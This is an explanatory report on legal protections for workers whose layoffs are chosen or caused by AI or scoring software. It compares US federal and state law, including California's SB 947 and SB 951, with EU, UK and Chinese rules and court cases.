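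The case also showed why a mistake would be hard to fix. Correcting one teacher's data could mean rerunning the whole analysis, which might change other teachers' scores. Similarly, if a layoff list has a fixed number of names, correcting one worker's place on it could change who else is laid off. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not verify. Private employees couldn't bring the same claim, because the constitutional guarantee applies to government employers, but a union could try to negotiate the same rule into a contract.

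Workers without a union can sometimes request their own records. Since 2023, employees of larger companies in California have had the right to request the personal information their employer holds about them, which can include conclusions it has drawn. One of the Californian plaintiffs could in principle ask Meta for her productivity score. She would not learn the cutoff or her colleagues' scores, and she generally couldn't sue over an incomplete answer. The health department's employees could spot errors in their records without a request, because their dismissal notices included their supposed performance ratings. If an employer printed the data used to score each worker on her notice, she could find a wrong rating or a missing month just as quickly.

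### Information without a remedy, and the reverse

These challenges have rarely produced both an explanation and a remedy. The Uber and Ola drivers established a right to information and had a court enforce it, but that right did not itself provide jobs or compensation. Houston's teachers got protection against the scores without learning the formula, because the judge treated the secrecy itself as the problem.

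By the end of August 2026, the Meta workers had not stopped the layoffs, and they had learned nothing about how the list was made beyond the seven criteria in Doan's statement. Mobley also had no remedy, but he had access to discovery and a chance to bring in other applicants. In theory, union grievances are the best option, because employers have a duty to share information and an arbitrator can reinstate people, but nobody has yet reported a major grievance over an AI-generated layoff list.

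If an arbitrator orders the audit that Orrick mentioned, and it shows that taking leave lowered people's chances of keeping their jobs, the Meta workers who brought the claim could win back pay or damages, which the court case did not give them. The thousands of others on the layoff list might never hear about the result.

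## United States law on automated dismissal and AI layoffs

No federal statute deals specifically with software that recommends layoffs. Laws on discrimination and protected leave still apply, and they make the employer liable whether it chose people with an AI model, a spreadsheet or a conversation between managers. Several states have added rules about the software itself. California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, is probably the most important of these for layoffs. From 1 July 2027, it will forbid employers in the state to dismiss anyone based solely on an automated system's output, but it doesn't mention layoffs, and its main duties depend on a threshold it doesn't define.

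### Laws that apply whatever tool the employer used

Family and Medical Leave Act regulations bar employers from treating protected leave as a "negative factor" in employment decisions. An employer that lays off someone who took leave must be able to show that the person would have lost their job anyway.

For the claims handler whose four months of parental leave entered her average as zeros, this is partly a matter of arithmetic. If her average over the eight months she worked would have put her above the cutoff, the leave cost her the job, and the insurer can't defend itself by pointing to the program's default setting. (The federal act usually protects only 12 weeks in a year, so she might need state law to cover the rest.)

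In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a government contractor's layoff based on scores that managers calculated by hand. The managers rated staff on performance, flexibility and critical skills, added points for length of service, and used the totals to choose whom to lay off. Of the 31 people laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old. The Court held that in an age case of this kind the employer has to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The employer would have the same burden if a model had produced the flexibility scores, and would struggle to meet it without knowing how the model measured flexibility.

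### The federal retreat from disparate impact

*Meacham* was a disparate impact case, and the federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority. That September the EEOC told its staff to close workers' complaints based only on disparate impact. The same policy led to the Justice Department's view that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional and to the proposal to withdraw the EEOC's guidelines.

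None of this repeals the law, which only Congress can change. A worker must still file a complaint with the EEOC first, but if the agency closes it, she can sue in her own name. She would then have to do without the EEOC, which could have demanded the employer's records and paid for the statistical analysis. Withdrawing the guidelines would remove official backing for the four-fifths rule, but that rule never bound the courts, which also consider tests of statistical significance.

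The constitutional argument could matter more in the long run. If the Supreme Court held that disparate impact law violates equal protection, similar state laws would also be at risk, because equal protection binds the states too. Those state laws remain in force for now, and some have become more specific about software.

Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council that took effect in October 2025 confirm that the state's discrimination law covers automated decision systems. The definition includes any computational process that helps a person make an employment decision. Employers must keep the related data for four years, and a court may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias. The record-keeping rule could be the most useful part for laid-off workers, because the system's scores should still exist when someone sues.

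An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect in January 2026. Employers may not use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect on decisions including discharge, and they must tell employees when they use AI for such decisions. They also may not use ZIP codes as a substitute for a protected characteristic such as race. The amendment doesn't require anyone to review the AI's output.

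Connecticut's 2026 law explicitly bars employers from using the automated tool as a defence to a discrimination claim, as National Law Review explains. The law firm Paul Hastings notes that courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, and thinks this will matter mainly in disparate impact cases. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring and promotion software since 2023, but its law doesn't cover layoffs.

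### What SB 947 requires

SB 947 regulates how an employer reaches a decision, so a worker doesn't have to show discrimination for the law to apply. The enacted text, available on GovBuddy's legislation tracker page *SB 947* (2026), defines an automated decision system as a process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that issues a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. The output must also assist or replace human discretion and materially affect people.

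A chatbot that names three people to lay off easily fits this definition. A weighted spreadsheet is a harder case. Its totals are scores, and "data analytics" is broad enough to cover them. But the statute excludes calculators and databases, and an employer could argue that a spreadsheet that multiplies and adds is a calculator.

The duties depend on how much the employer relied on the system:

| Reliance on the system | What the employer must do |
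|---|---|
| Sole | The employer may not make the decision this way |
| Primary | Have a person corroborate the decision, and give the employee a written notice |
| Less than primary | Nothing specific to discipline or termination |

To corroborate a decision, the reviewer can use managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. But the reviewer may instead use the data that went into the output, which is a serious weakness because the reviewer can then mistake an error in that data for corroboration. If a program has counted a claims handler's leave as four months without a closed claim, a reviewer who opens the same records will find the same gap.

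If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer may still dismiss the employee for other reasons.

The employer must give the notice when it tells the employee of the decision, as a separate document in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact, mention the employee's right to request a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data, and state that the employer may not retaliate. She isn't entitled to her score, the weights, the cutoff or the name of the vendor.

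The penalty is $500 per violation. California's Labor Commissioner may investigate, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors may also sue, and can seek injunctions and punitive damages. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a clause that would have let workers themselves sue for damages. Workers may try to sue under a different California law, which lets employees seek some Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf.

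Some employers fall outside the law entirely or in part. A union contract can waive it if the contract does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. The law also exempts systems that employers need to meet certain federal aviation, defence and space requirements.

SB 947 covers "a disciplinary or termination decision" but defines neither term, so it is unclear whether the law applies to layoffs. In ordinary English, laying someone off terminates their employment, and California courts tend to read worker protection laws generously. But an employer could point out that the state's layoff notice law, which Newsom amended the same day, distinguishes a "layoff" from a "termination", which it uses to mean the closing of an operation. The evidence SB 947 suggests, such as witness interviews and customer reviews, also suits a dispute about one person's conduct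 better than a cut of two hundred jobs. The broader reading seems more likely to win, since an employer could otherwise avoid the law by dismissing people in groups, but a court will probably have to decide.

### What California gave up after the SB 7 veto

SB 947 is the second attempt at such a law. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025. In his veto message, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought that limiting the use of customer ratings would deprive employers of a way to reward good work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the message.

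The same senator, Jerry McNerney, returned with a narrower bill, and legislators narrowed it again after the committee's analysis of June 2026. The text of SB 7 in LegiScan's *CA SB7* (2025) shows how much changed:

| | SB 7, vetoed | SB 947, June 2026 draft | SB 947, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | Usually 30 days | None | None |
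| Human check under primary reliance | Review the output and any other relevant information | Independent investigation | Corroborate, if need be from the system's own data |
| If the check fails | No rule | Employer may not use the output | Employer may not use the output |
| Access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Copy of the last 12 months | Description |
| Naming the vendor | In the advance notice | On request | Not required |

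SB 7 would also have required employers to keep an up-to-date list of their automated systems. The list would have included systems that score workers for layoffs, so an investigator could have started with it.

The June draft also banned systems that predict a worker's behaviour, beliefs or intentions if the employer meant to use the prediction in an employment decision. That would have covered estimates of who is likely to resign. The enacted law dropped this general ban. It forbids an employer to use a system to "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights, where the draft had "or" instead of "and". An employer could therefore argue that predicting who will ask for leave or join a union is lawful as long as it doesn't act on the prediction.

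Separate privacy regulations, which SB 947 leaves in force, still provide for some advance notice. From January 2027, larger businesses in California must notify people before using technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, including termination. But those rules don't apply if a person who understands the output considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. A company can therefore avoid giving notice by having a reviewer who meets these conditions, or by persuading a regulator that it has one.

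The union federation that sponsored SB 947 and its allies argued that automated management is faster and more secretive than anything employers had before, so mistakes spread further and workers can't see them. Their letter cited Resume Builder's figure for managers who let AI decide without human input, but that figure wasn't specific to dismissals. Their argument about secrecy is stronger, and the enacted law gives workers the least protection on that point because it requires no general disclosure of which systems an employer uses.

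Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that the bill would burden low-risk uses, expose small firms to costly lawsuits over any mistake, and discourage tools that could reduce bias. The objection about low-risk uses was reasonable for SB 7, whose notices covered systems affecting schedules and training as well as dismissals. It is much weaker against the final law, whose review and notice duties apply only to discipline and termination. The fear of lawsuits also looks exaggerated now that the law gives workers no express right to sue.

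Each side had reason to accept the result. CDF Labor Law, a firm that advises employers, warned of "a significant new set of obligations" in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), but the title also shows how little the employer has to change. In the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, called the four workplace bills Newsom signed a beginning.

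### A manager who says the score was one factor

Suppose the insurer with sixty claims handlers is in California and has to cut twelve of them in August 2027. A program ranks all sixty. The head of claims lays off eleven of the twelve lowest scorers. He keeps the other because she is the only one who speaks Portuguese, and lays off the thirteenth-lowest scorer instead. One of the eleven is the handler who took parental leave. When she complains, he replies that the score was only one factor, along with her ratings and what he knew about the team.

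He has a fair answer to the charge of sole reliance, but perhaps not for every employee. The Portuguese speaker's case shows that he used his own judgment about her and her replacement. It doesn't show that he thought about the other eleven, and the ban applies to each dismissal decision.

Primary reliance is harder to settle because the law doesn't define "primarily". An investigator could compare his list with the twelve lowest scores. He chose eleven of those twelve people, while choosing without regard to the scores would have included about 2.4 of them by chance (12 × 12/60). But a good manager and a good scoring program should often agree, so the overlap is suspicious without being conclusive. It would help to know whether he had written down any names before he saw the ranking, and how long he spent on each person. His mention of her ratings is weak evidence if the score already included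 them.

The larger problem is that the insurer makes this judgment first. If it accepts his account, it doesn't owe the handler corroboration, notice or a description of her data. She may never learn that there was a score, so she won't know she has anything to complain about. An employer that wants to avoid the duties has a strong incentive to call the score one factor among several, and managers who followed the score may sincerely believe they didn't.

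The law tries to deal with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to show either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. However, the clause that triggers the shift refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", and "termination" appears only later in the same sentence. "Deactivation" means closing a gig worker's account, and legislators had removed the word from most of the bill. This looks like a drafting mistake, but the insurer's lawyers would argue that the burden doesn't shift for a layoff.

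Even if the Labor Commissioner found that the employer had relied primarily on the program, the employer would owe only $6,000 for twelve missing notices, at $500 each, unless a court added punitive damages. The handler would do better to rely on leave law, under which she could recover lost pay or her job. SB 947 would have helped her mainly by requiring the employer to tell her, on the day of her dismissal, that a program had scored her.

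Connecticut has set a lower threshold and will require employers to tell workers when automated technology is a "substantial factor" in decisions such as firing, according to the CHRO Association's *Connecticut’s New AI Law Puts Employers on Notice*. A manager who says that the system's score was one factor among several comes close to admitting that it was a substantial one. The law excludes ordinary spreadsheets. The duty to tell workers starts in October 2027, according to Nixon Peabody's *Connecticut’s new AI legislation* (2026).

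### SB 951 and notices that AI caused a layoff

Newsom signed SB 951 on the same day as SB 947. SB 951 deals with AI that replaces work, not with how employers choose whom to dismiss. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) says SB 951 starts in July 2027, but that is SB 947's start date. SB 951 doesn't set one, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws.

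California already required 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which means one affecting at least 50 employees within 30 days at a site that has had 75 or more staff in the past year. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* confirms that SB 951 leaves those thresholds, the notice period and the penalties alone. It adds a disclosure for layoffs that AI or other automation causes "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the employer must then put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice and report:

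- how many of the layoffs are substantially due to the technology, in which occupations and where;
- which of the workers' functions it will automate;
- what type of AI system or other technology is responsible.

The state's employment department will publish summaries of these notices and a statewide count each quarter.

Earlier drafts would have required more of employers. One required 90 days' notice and covered employers with as few as 25 workers. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) examined a version that would have given some displaced workers the first chance at other jobs with the employer and made employers report when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The enacted law replaces those reports with a single state study, due by January 2028.

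The July version also applied only to layoffs "caused in whole" by AI. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, pointed out that this would be almost impossible to prove, because a company usually has several reasons for cutting jobs. The committee agreed and broadened the test to "in whole or in substantial part".

### New York's unticked box

New York has required a similar disclosure since March 2025. An employer that files a layoff notice there must say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the cuts and, if so, name the technology. After nearly a year, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering almost 28,300 workers, and none of the employers had named AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*.

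Outside those filings, employers mention AI often. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts announced job cuts, attributes about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million American cuts in 2025 to AI, or a little under 5 percent. At that rate, New York employers would have named AI for about 1,300 of the 28,300 workers. The comparison is rough, because a few very large announcements could account for much of the national total, but it is still surprising that New York employers named it for none. The share has since risen, and Giella reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21 percent, in the first eleven months of 2026.

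One explanation is that companies exaggerate AI's role to investors. The committee's analysis of SB 951 cites a Resume.org survey in which 59 percent of hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than other reasons. Another is that companies understate AI's role to the state, because ticking the box brings bad publicity and no benefit. Employers could easily be doing both. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, blames the lack of clear guidance about what counts and whether employers must answer.

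The Silicon Valley group used New York's record to argue that employers can rarely attribute a layoff solely to AI. But according to National Law Review, the question on New York's form is only whether technology contributed. If employers leave the box blank even under that broad wording, California's "substantial part" test won't produce much more disclosure by itself. California does, however, ask for details that an employer filing a false notice would have to omit or invent, and reporters will be able to use the state's published summaries to compare a company's notice with what its chief executive told investors.

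New York's legislature has since passed a broader bill that would require public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on jobs lost, jobs created and hours cut because of AI. They would also have to describe how humans oversee their AI systems. The governor hadn't signed the bill by late August 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Connecticut began asking a question like New York's in October 2026.

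All of these disclosures cover why jobs were cut but not how employers chose whom to lay off, and a cut as small as the insurer's wouldn't require a California notice anyway. The notice under SB 947 does cover selection, but only the employee receives it. Because SB 947 doesn't provide for a public count, California will have official figures on jobs lost to AI but not on how many people AI selected.

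### Congress and attempts to override the states

The main federal bill on AI layoffs has the same gap. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. The No Robot Bosses Act, which senators introduced in 2023 but Congress didn't pass, was closer to SB 947. It would have barred employers from relying only on automated systems in employment decisions.

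Some federal lawmakers and President Trump have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so employers have to follow these laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

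The order singled out Colorado, which in 2024 had passed a much broader law on AI in important decisions, including employment. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to let workers appeal unfavorable decisions to a human where feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026 to give themselves time to rewrite it, so the 2024 text may not reflect what Colorado employers must do now.

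SB 947 would be harder to challenge than Colorado's original law because it places no duties on the companies that develop AI models, and it regulates how employers dismiss people, which states have long done.

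## European, British and Chinese law

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. In Europe, Britain and China, an employer usually needs a reason the law accepts, so a worker who suspects that software selected her for layoff can challenge the grounds and procedure for the cut, as well as any discrimination.

To compare the rules, suppose that a logistics company with 100 employees, all at one site, has to make ten redundant (lay them off) in December 2026. A vendor's machine-learning program ranks all 100. The operations manager reads the ranking for twenty minutes and approves the bottom ten for redundancy. One of them is a route planner who spent four months on sick leave, which the program counted as time without output.

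### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. Dismissal has legal effects, so the dispute would be about whether the decision was "solely" automated. The company would say that a manager approved the system's list, much as Uber told the Dutch courts that a team had reviewed its drivers' cases.

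The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that defence harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

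The court disagreed. Banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when SCHUFA's score was too low, so producing the score already counted as an automated decision. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring, and the bank couldn't because it generally didn't know how the scoring worked.

The ruling depends heavily on how the banks used the scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out. The logistics manager accepted all ten names, which looks similar. But one list is weak evidence of a habit, and the planner would have a stronger case if managers had also accepted nearly every name in earlier rounds. If this manager had replaced two or three of the names, the answer would be much less certain, because the court set no percentage as a threshold.

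Another difference is that SCHUFA scored people on its own account. When a vendor ranks staff on an employer's instructions, the employer normally remains legally in charge of both the ranking and the dismissals. The planner can therefore put her questions to her employer, which may need the vendor's help to answer them.

If Article 22 applies, the company broke the law whether or not the planner objected, because the CJEU reads the article as a ban. There are three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. None fits well. The manager could have compared 100 people without leaving the choice to a program, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing automated decisions that a contract requires even where a person could have made them, which would weaken the planner's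 argument. Regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer's request for consent. The sick leave also weakens the company's position, since Article 22 restricts the use of health data even when an exception applies.

The planner would also be entitled to information about the program's logic. In a 2025 case about a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the CJEU held that this information must explain, in terms the person can understand, how their data led to the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

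If the manager's review was real, Article 22 doesn't apply, but the rest of the GDPR does. The company must keep personal data accurate and be able to show that it did. Recording four months of sick leave as four months of zero output is arguably inaccurate. The planner can ask for her data, demand a correction and claim compensation for harm, and a regulator can fine the company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. Whether she gets her job back depends mainly on national dismissal law.

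### The AI Act's duties on providers and employers

The EU's AI Act regulates both the ranking program as a product and the employer's use of it. Its strictest ordinary rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those intended for decisions about promotion or termination and those that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. The act's preamble explains that such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and can repeat old patterns of discrimination.

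The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that not every AI system a personnel department uses is high-risk. Systems with little influence on decisions are exempt, such as one that only does a narrow procedural task. The logistics company's program can't be exempt, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and ranking 100 employees by predicted or measured performance is profiling. A spreadsheet that adds up weights chosen by the personnel department could make the same mistake about sick leave, but it probably falls outside the act altogether, since the preamble excludes software that only follows rules people wrote.

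The act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which here is the employer:

| Subject | Provider | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check the data used to develop the system for bias and gaps | Make sure the data it feeds in are relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand and override it | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it |
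| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Information | Supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks | Tell staff and their representatives before using the system at work |

The provider also has to assess whether the system meets the requirements before selling it, and register it in an EU database. It must also design the system to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. In the planner's case, the vendor should explain in its instructions how the program treats missing months, and the company should check that its absence records fit those instructions. She could also ask the company to explain clearly the program's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, though the explanation would not necessarily include her colleagues' scores.

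An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose, such as choosing whom to dismiss, can unintentionally become a provider and take on a provider's legal duties. For example, if a manager pastes sixty performance reviews into ChatGPT and asks which twelve people to lay off, her employer may take on obligations it has no practical way of meeting. It is uncertain how regulators will treat this kind of improvised use.

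None of these high-risk duties would apply to a redundancy round in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the act in July, and National Law Review reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for employment systems. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. Providers that follow these standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the act.

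The high-risk rules won't cover every ranking program even after the new start date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment clarified a grace period for existing systems. A system that reaches the market before the start date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could buy a program in 2027 and keep using it without the rules applying, although a machine-learning product that never changes is likely to lose customers.

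Since February 2025, employers have been banned from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Software like the video interview tool that assessed the MAC make-up artists' expressions could fall under this ban if it inferred emotions from them.

### Platform workers and a proposed rule for everyone else

The clearest European rule on who may end someone's work covers only digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. The rule protects self-employed people as well as employees. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

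Unlike the GDPR, the directive also requires reviewers to have the competence, training and authority to override the system, and it bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. This protection could matter as much as the requirement for a human decision, because a manager who fears trouble for missing a savings target has a reason to approve whatever the program recommends.

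If the logistics company's 100 workers were couriers on an app, the directive would not allow the program to close the ten accounts by itself. But the directive sets no minimum time or amount of evidence for a human decision, so the parties could still argue over whether a manager who spent twenty minutes with a list had really made the decision.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four missed it. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) named three of the four, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, and estimated that about half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation. The fourth is apparently Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország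 tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, an article for the Hungarian news site 444.

*Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) describes a Czech draft law whose main provisions were expected to start in January 2027. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound (2026), an EU agency that studies working conditions. A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has passed a law to implement it. Until then, a courier whose account an app has closed has to rely on the GDPR, as the Uber and Ola drivers did.

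In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a general law on algorithmic management, which would extend similar protections to ordinary workplaces. Among other things, Parliament wanted humans to make decisions on hiring and dismissal. Only the Commission can propose such a law, and it doesn't have to, but it must explain a refusal. The Commission had already begun asking unions and employers whether a planned Quality Jobs Act should cover algorithmic management. No general EU law on the subject is in force, so a warehouse employee has fewer specific protections against a software-led dismissal than a self-employed courier in Italy.

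### Consultation before collective redundancies

A 1998 EU directive requires employers to consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies. It lets countries choose between thresholds. Under one option, the duty begins at a site with 100 to 299 staff when the employer plans to dismiss at least 10 percent of them within 30 days. The logistics company's ten cuts just meet this threshold. Under the other, the duty begins at 20 dismissals within 90 days, so the company wouldn't have to consult.

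Where the duty applies, the company must give the representatives all relevant information. It must state in writing the reasons for the cuts, the number of people affected and the criteria it proposes for choosing them. The two sides must discuss ways to avoid or reduce the redundancies. The directive doesn't mention software, so a company could write "performance and skills" and claim to have disclosed its criteria without mentioning the program that uses them to rank employees.

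Disclosing only that performance is a criterion would be a weak reading of "all relevant information", because representatives can't usefully discuss it without knowing what counts as performance and how much weight it carries. If the logistics company had to disclose that output was an annual total, someone would probably ask about sick leave before the planner lost her job. It is less clear whether the representatives could demand the vendor's documentation. Under the directive, an employer can't excuse missing information by saying that its parent company made the decision and withheld the details, but there is no equivalent rule for vendors.

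Timing is the bigger problem for the logistics company. The CJEU held in *Junk v Kühnel* (2005) that an employer may not give notice of dismissal until consultation has ended. If the manager has already approved ten names, the company will struggle to show that it consulted while the representatives could still influence the outcome.

National law can go much further. In Germany, a works council (an elected body that represents a workplace's staff) must agree to any guidelines for selecting people for dismissal, and a 2021 amendment confirms that this applies when AI helps to draw them up. If the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats hiring an expert as necessary, and the employer normally pays. For ordinary redundancies, an employer must choose among comparable staff by length of service, age, family support obligations and severe disability, so a German logistics company could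 not simply dismiss the ten people with the lowest productivity scores. The employer may, however, exempt people whose skills it particularly needs.

### Britain's looser data rule and its older test of fairness

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR. Since February 2026 employers have been allowed to make most significant decisions by purely automated means, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. A decision counts as purely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and employers must consider how far it relied on profiling when they judge this.

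Data protection law would therefore allow a British logistics company to let the program choose ten people without asking a manager, and offer human review afterwards. But the old restrictions still largely apply to decisions based even partly on special categories of data, which include health. If the score uses the planner's sickness records, the company probably needs her explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest. A court might have to decide whether a month left blank in an output column because of her sick leave counts as health data.

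Employment law is a more serious obstacle to automated redundancies. Employees with two years' service can claim unfair dismissal, and the qualifying period is due to fall to six months in January 2027. Redundancy is an acceptable reason for dismissal, but a tribunal asks whether the employer acted reasonably. Since *Williams v Compair Maxam* (1982), tribunals have looked for early warning, consultation, selection criteria that don't depend only on one manager's opinion, fair application of those criteria, and a search for other work in the company. Britain's threshold for collective consultation is 20 dismissals at one establishment within 90 days. A company dismissing ten people would fall below it but would still have to consult each of them individually.

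Tribunals ask whether the employer had a reasonable system and applied it fairly, and the Court of Appeal warned in *British Aerospace v Green* (1995) against re-marking individual scores. In *Haycocks v ADP RPO* (2024), the same court upheld the dismissal of a recruiter who came last in his team and learned his scores only at his internal appeal, because the appeal had given him enough of a chance to dispute them. An employer using software could rely on both cases, but it would need someone at the appeal who could explain the planner's score and change it. If the manager can only repeat that the program ranked her ninety-fourth, the company will find it hard to show that it applied its criteria fairly.

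Correcting scores for absence can also lead to discrimination. In *Eversheds v De Belin* (2011), a law firm chose which of two lawyers to lay off partly by how quickly clients paid for their work. The woman had been on maternity leave, so the firm gave her the maximum score on that measure, and her male colleague lost his job by half a point. He won a sex discrimination claim because the firm could have protected her more proportionately by comparing both lawyers over the last period when she was at work. A program that replaced every absent month with a perfect score could cause the same problem for many people at once.

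### Chinese courts and jobs taken over by AI

The recent Chinese rulings are about AI replacing people's work rather than software choosing whom to lay off. The central provision is Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law, which lets an employer end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The employer then owes statutory severance pay. If the dismissal is unlawful, the worker can claim double that amount.

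A map data collector in Beijing had worked for his employer since 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection with AI and abolished his department, and later that year it dismissed him. An arbitration panel and two courts found the dismissal unlawful, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). They reasoned that the law covers unforeseeable events beyond the employer's control, whereas this company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and could not pass the ordinary risk of new technology on to an employee. The company also lacked evidence that it had tried to agree on new terms with him.

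Zhou, a quality supervisor in Hangzhou, checked the output of AI models before AI took over his job. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the company offered him a lower position and cut his monthly salary from 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) to 15,000. When he refused, it dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan. Arbitrators and two courts sided with Zhou, finding that the contract could still be performed and that a 40 percent pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. Wang (2026), in *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal*, reports that the court ordered the company to pay more than 260,000 yuan.

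A Guangzhou company abolished the position of a graphic designer named Wei after buying an AI drawing system, and paid him about 41,000 yuan. According to *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (许, 2026), an arbitrator rejected his claim, but two courts awarded him about 35,000 yuan more. The company still employed designers for complete projects, and Wei said he would have accepted such a job. It had discussed only severance with him and offered no training.

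A finance cashier in Shenzhen named Kang won another 78,000 yuan, according to *以岗位被AI取代为由裁员，是否合法？* (北京日报, Beijing Daily, 2026). The company's documents showed how it had decided to reorganise but didn't prove that new software had made abolishing the job necessary. The company had judged Kang unsuitable for its vacancies before the two sides talked, and then said it would not pursue a transfer. Its own trade union had objected to the dismissal.

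These decisions agree more on the results than on the rule. The Beijing reasoning would cover nearly every employer that adopts AI voluntarily, since a company can almost always foresee its own investment. The Shenzhen article takes the same view. But Chen Shiyuan, the appeal judge in Wei's case, said the question has no blanket answer. In *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026), a report by China National Radio (央广网), she says courts should ask whether AI's replacement of a particular job was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control, whether the job had permanently disappeared, and whether training or a transfer could have saved the contract. An employer whose whole trade had suddenly become obsolete might pass her test.

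The employers paid compensation, but the workers still lost their jobs. The awards also look like a weak deterrent. Wei's employer paid about 76,000 yuan in total, which a company could plausibly recover by saving one designer's salary. Pak (2026) reports in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI but employees remain anxious* that people are still worried despite the rulings. Courts and officials published several of these cases as examples for others to follow. These cases don't bind other courts as an American appeal ruling can, but they indicate what officials want. Fortune (2026) links the Hangzhou decision to the government's interest in a stable labour market at a time of slow growth and high youth unemployment.

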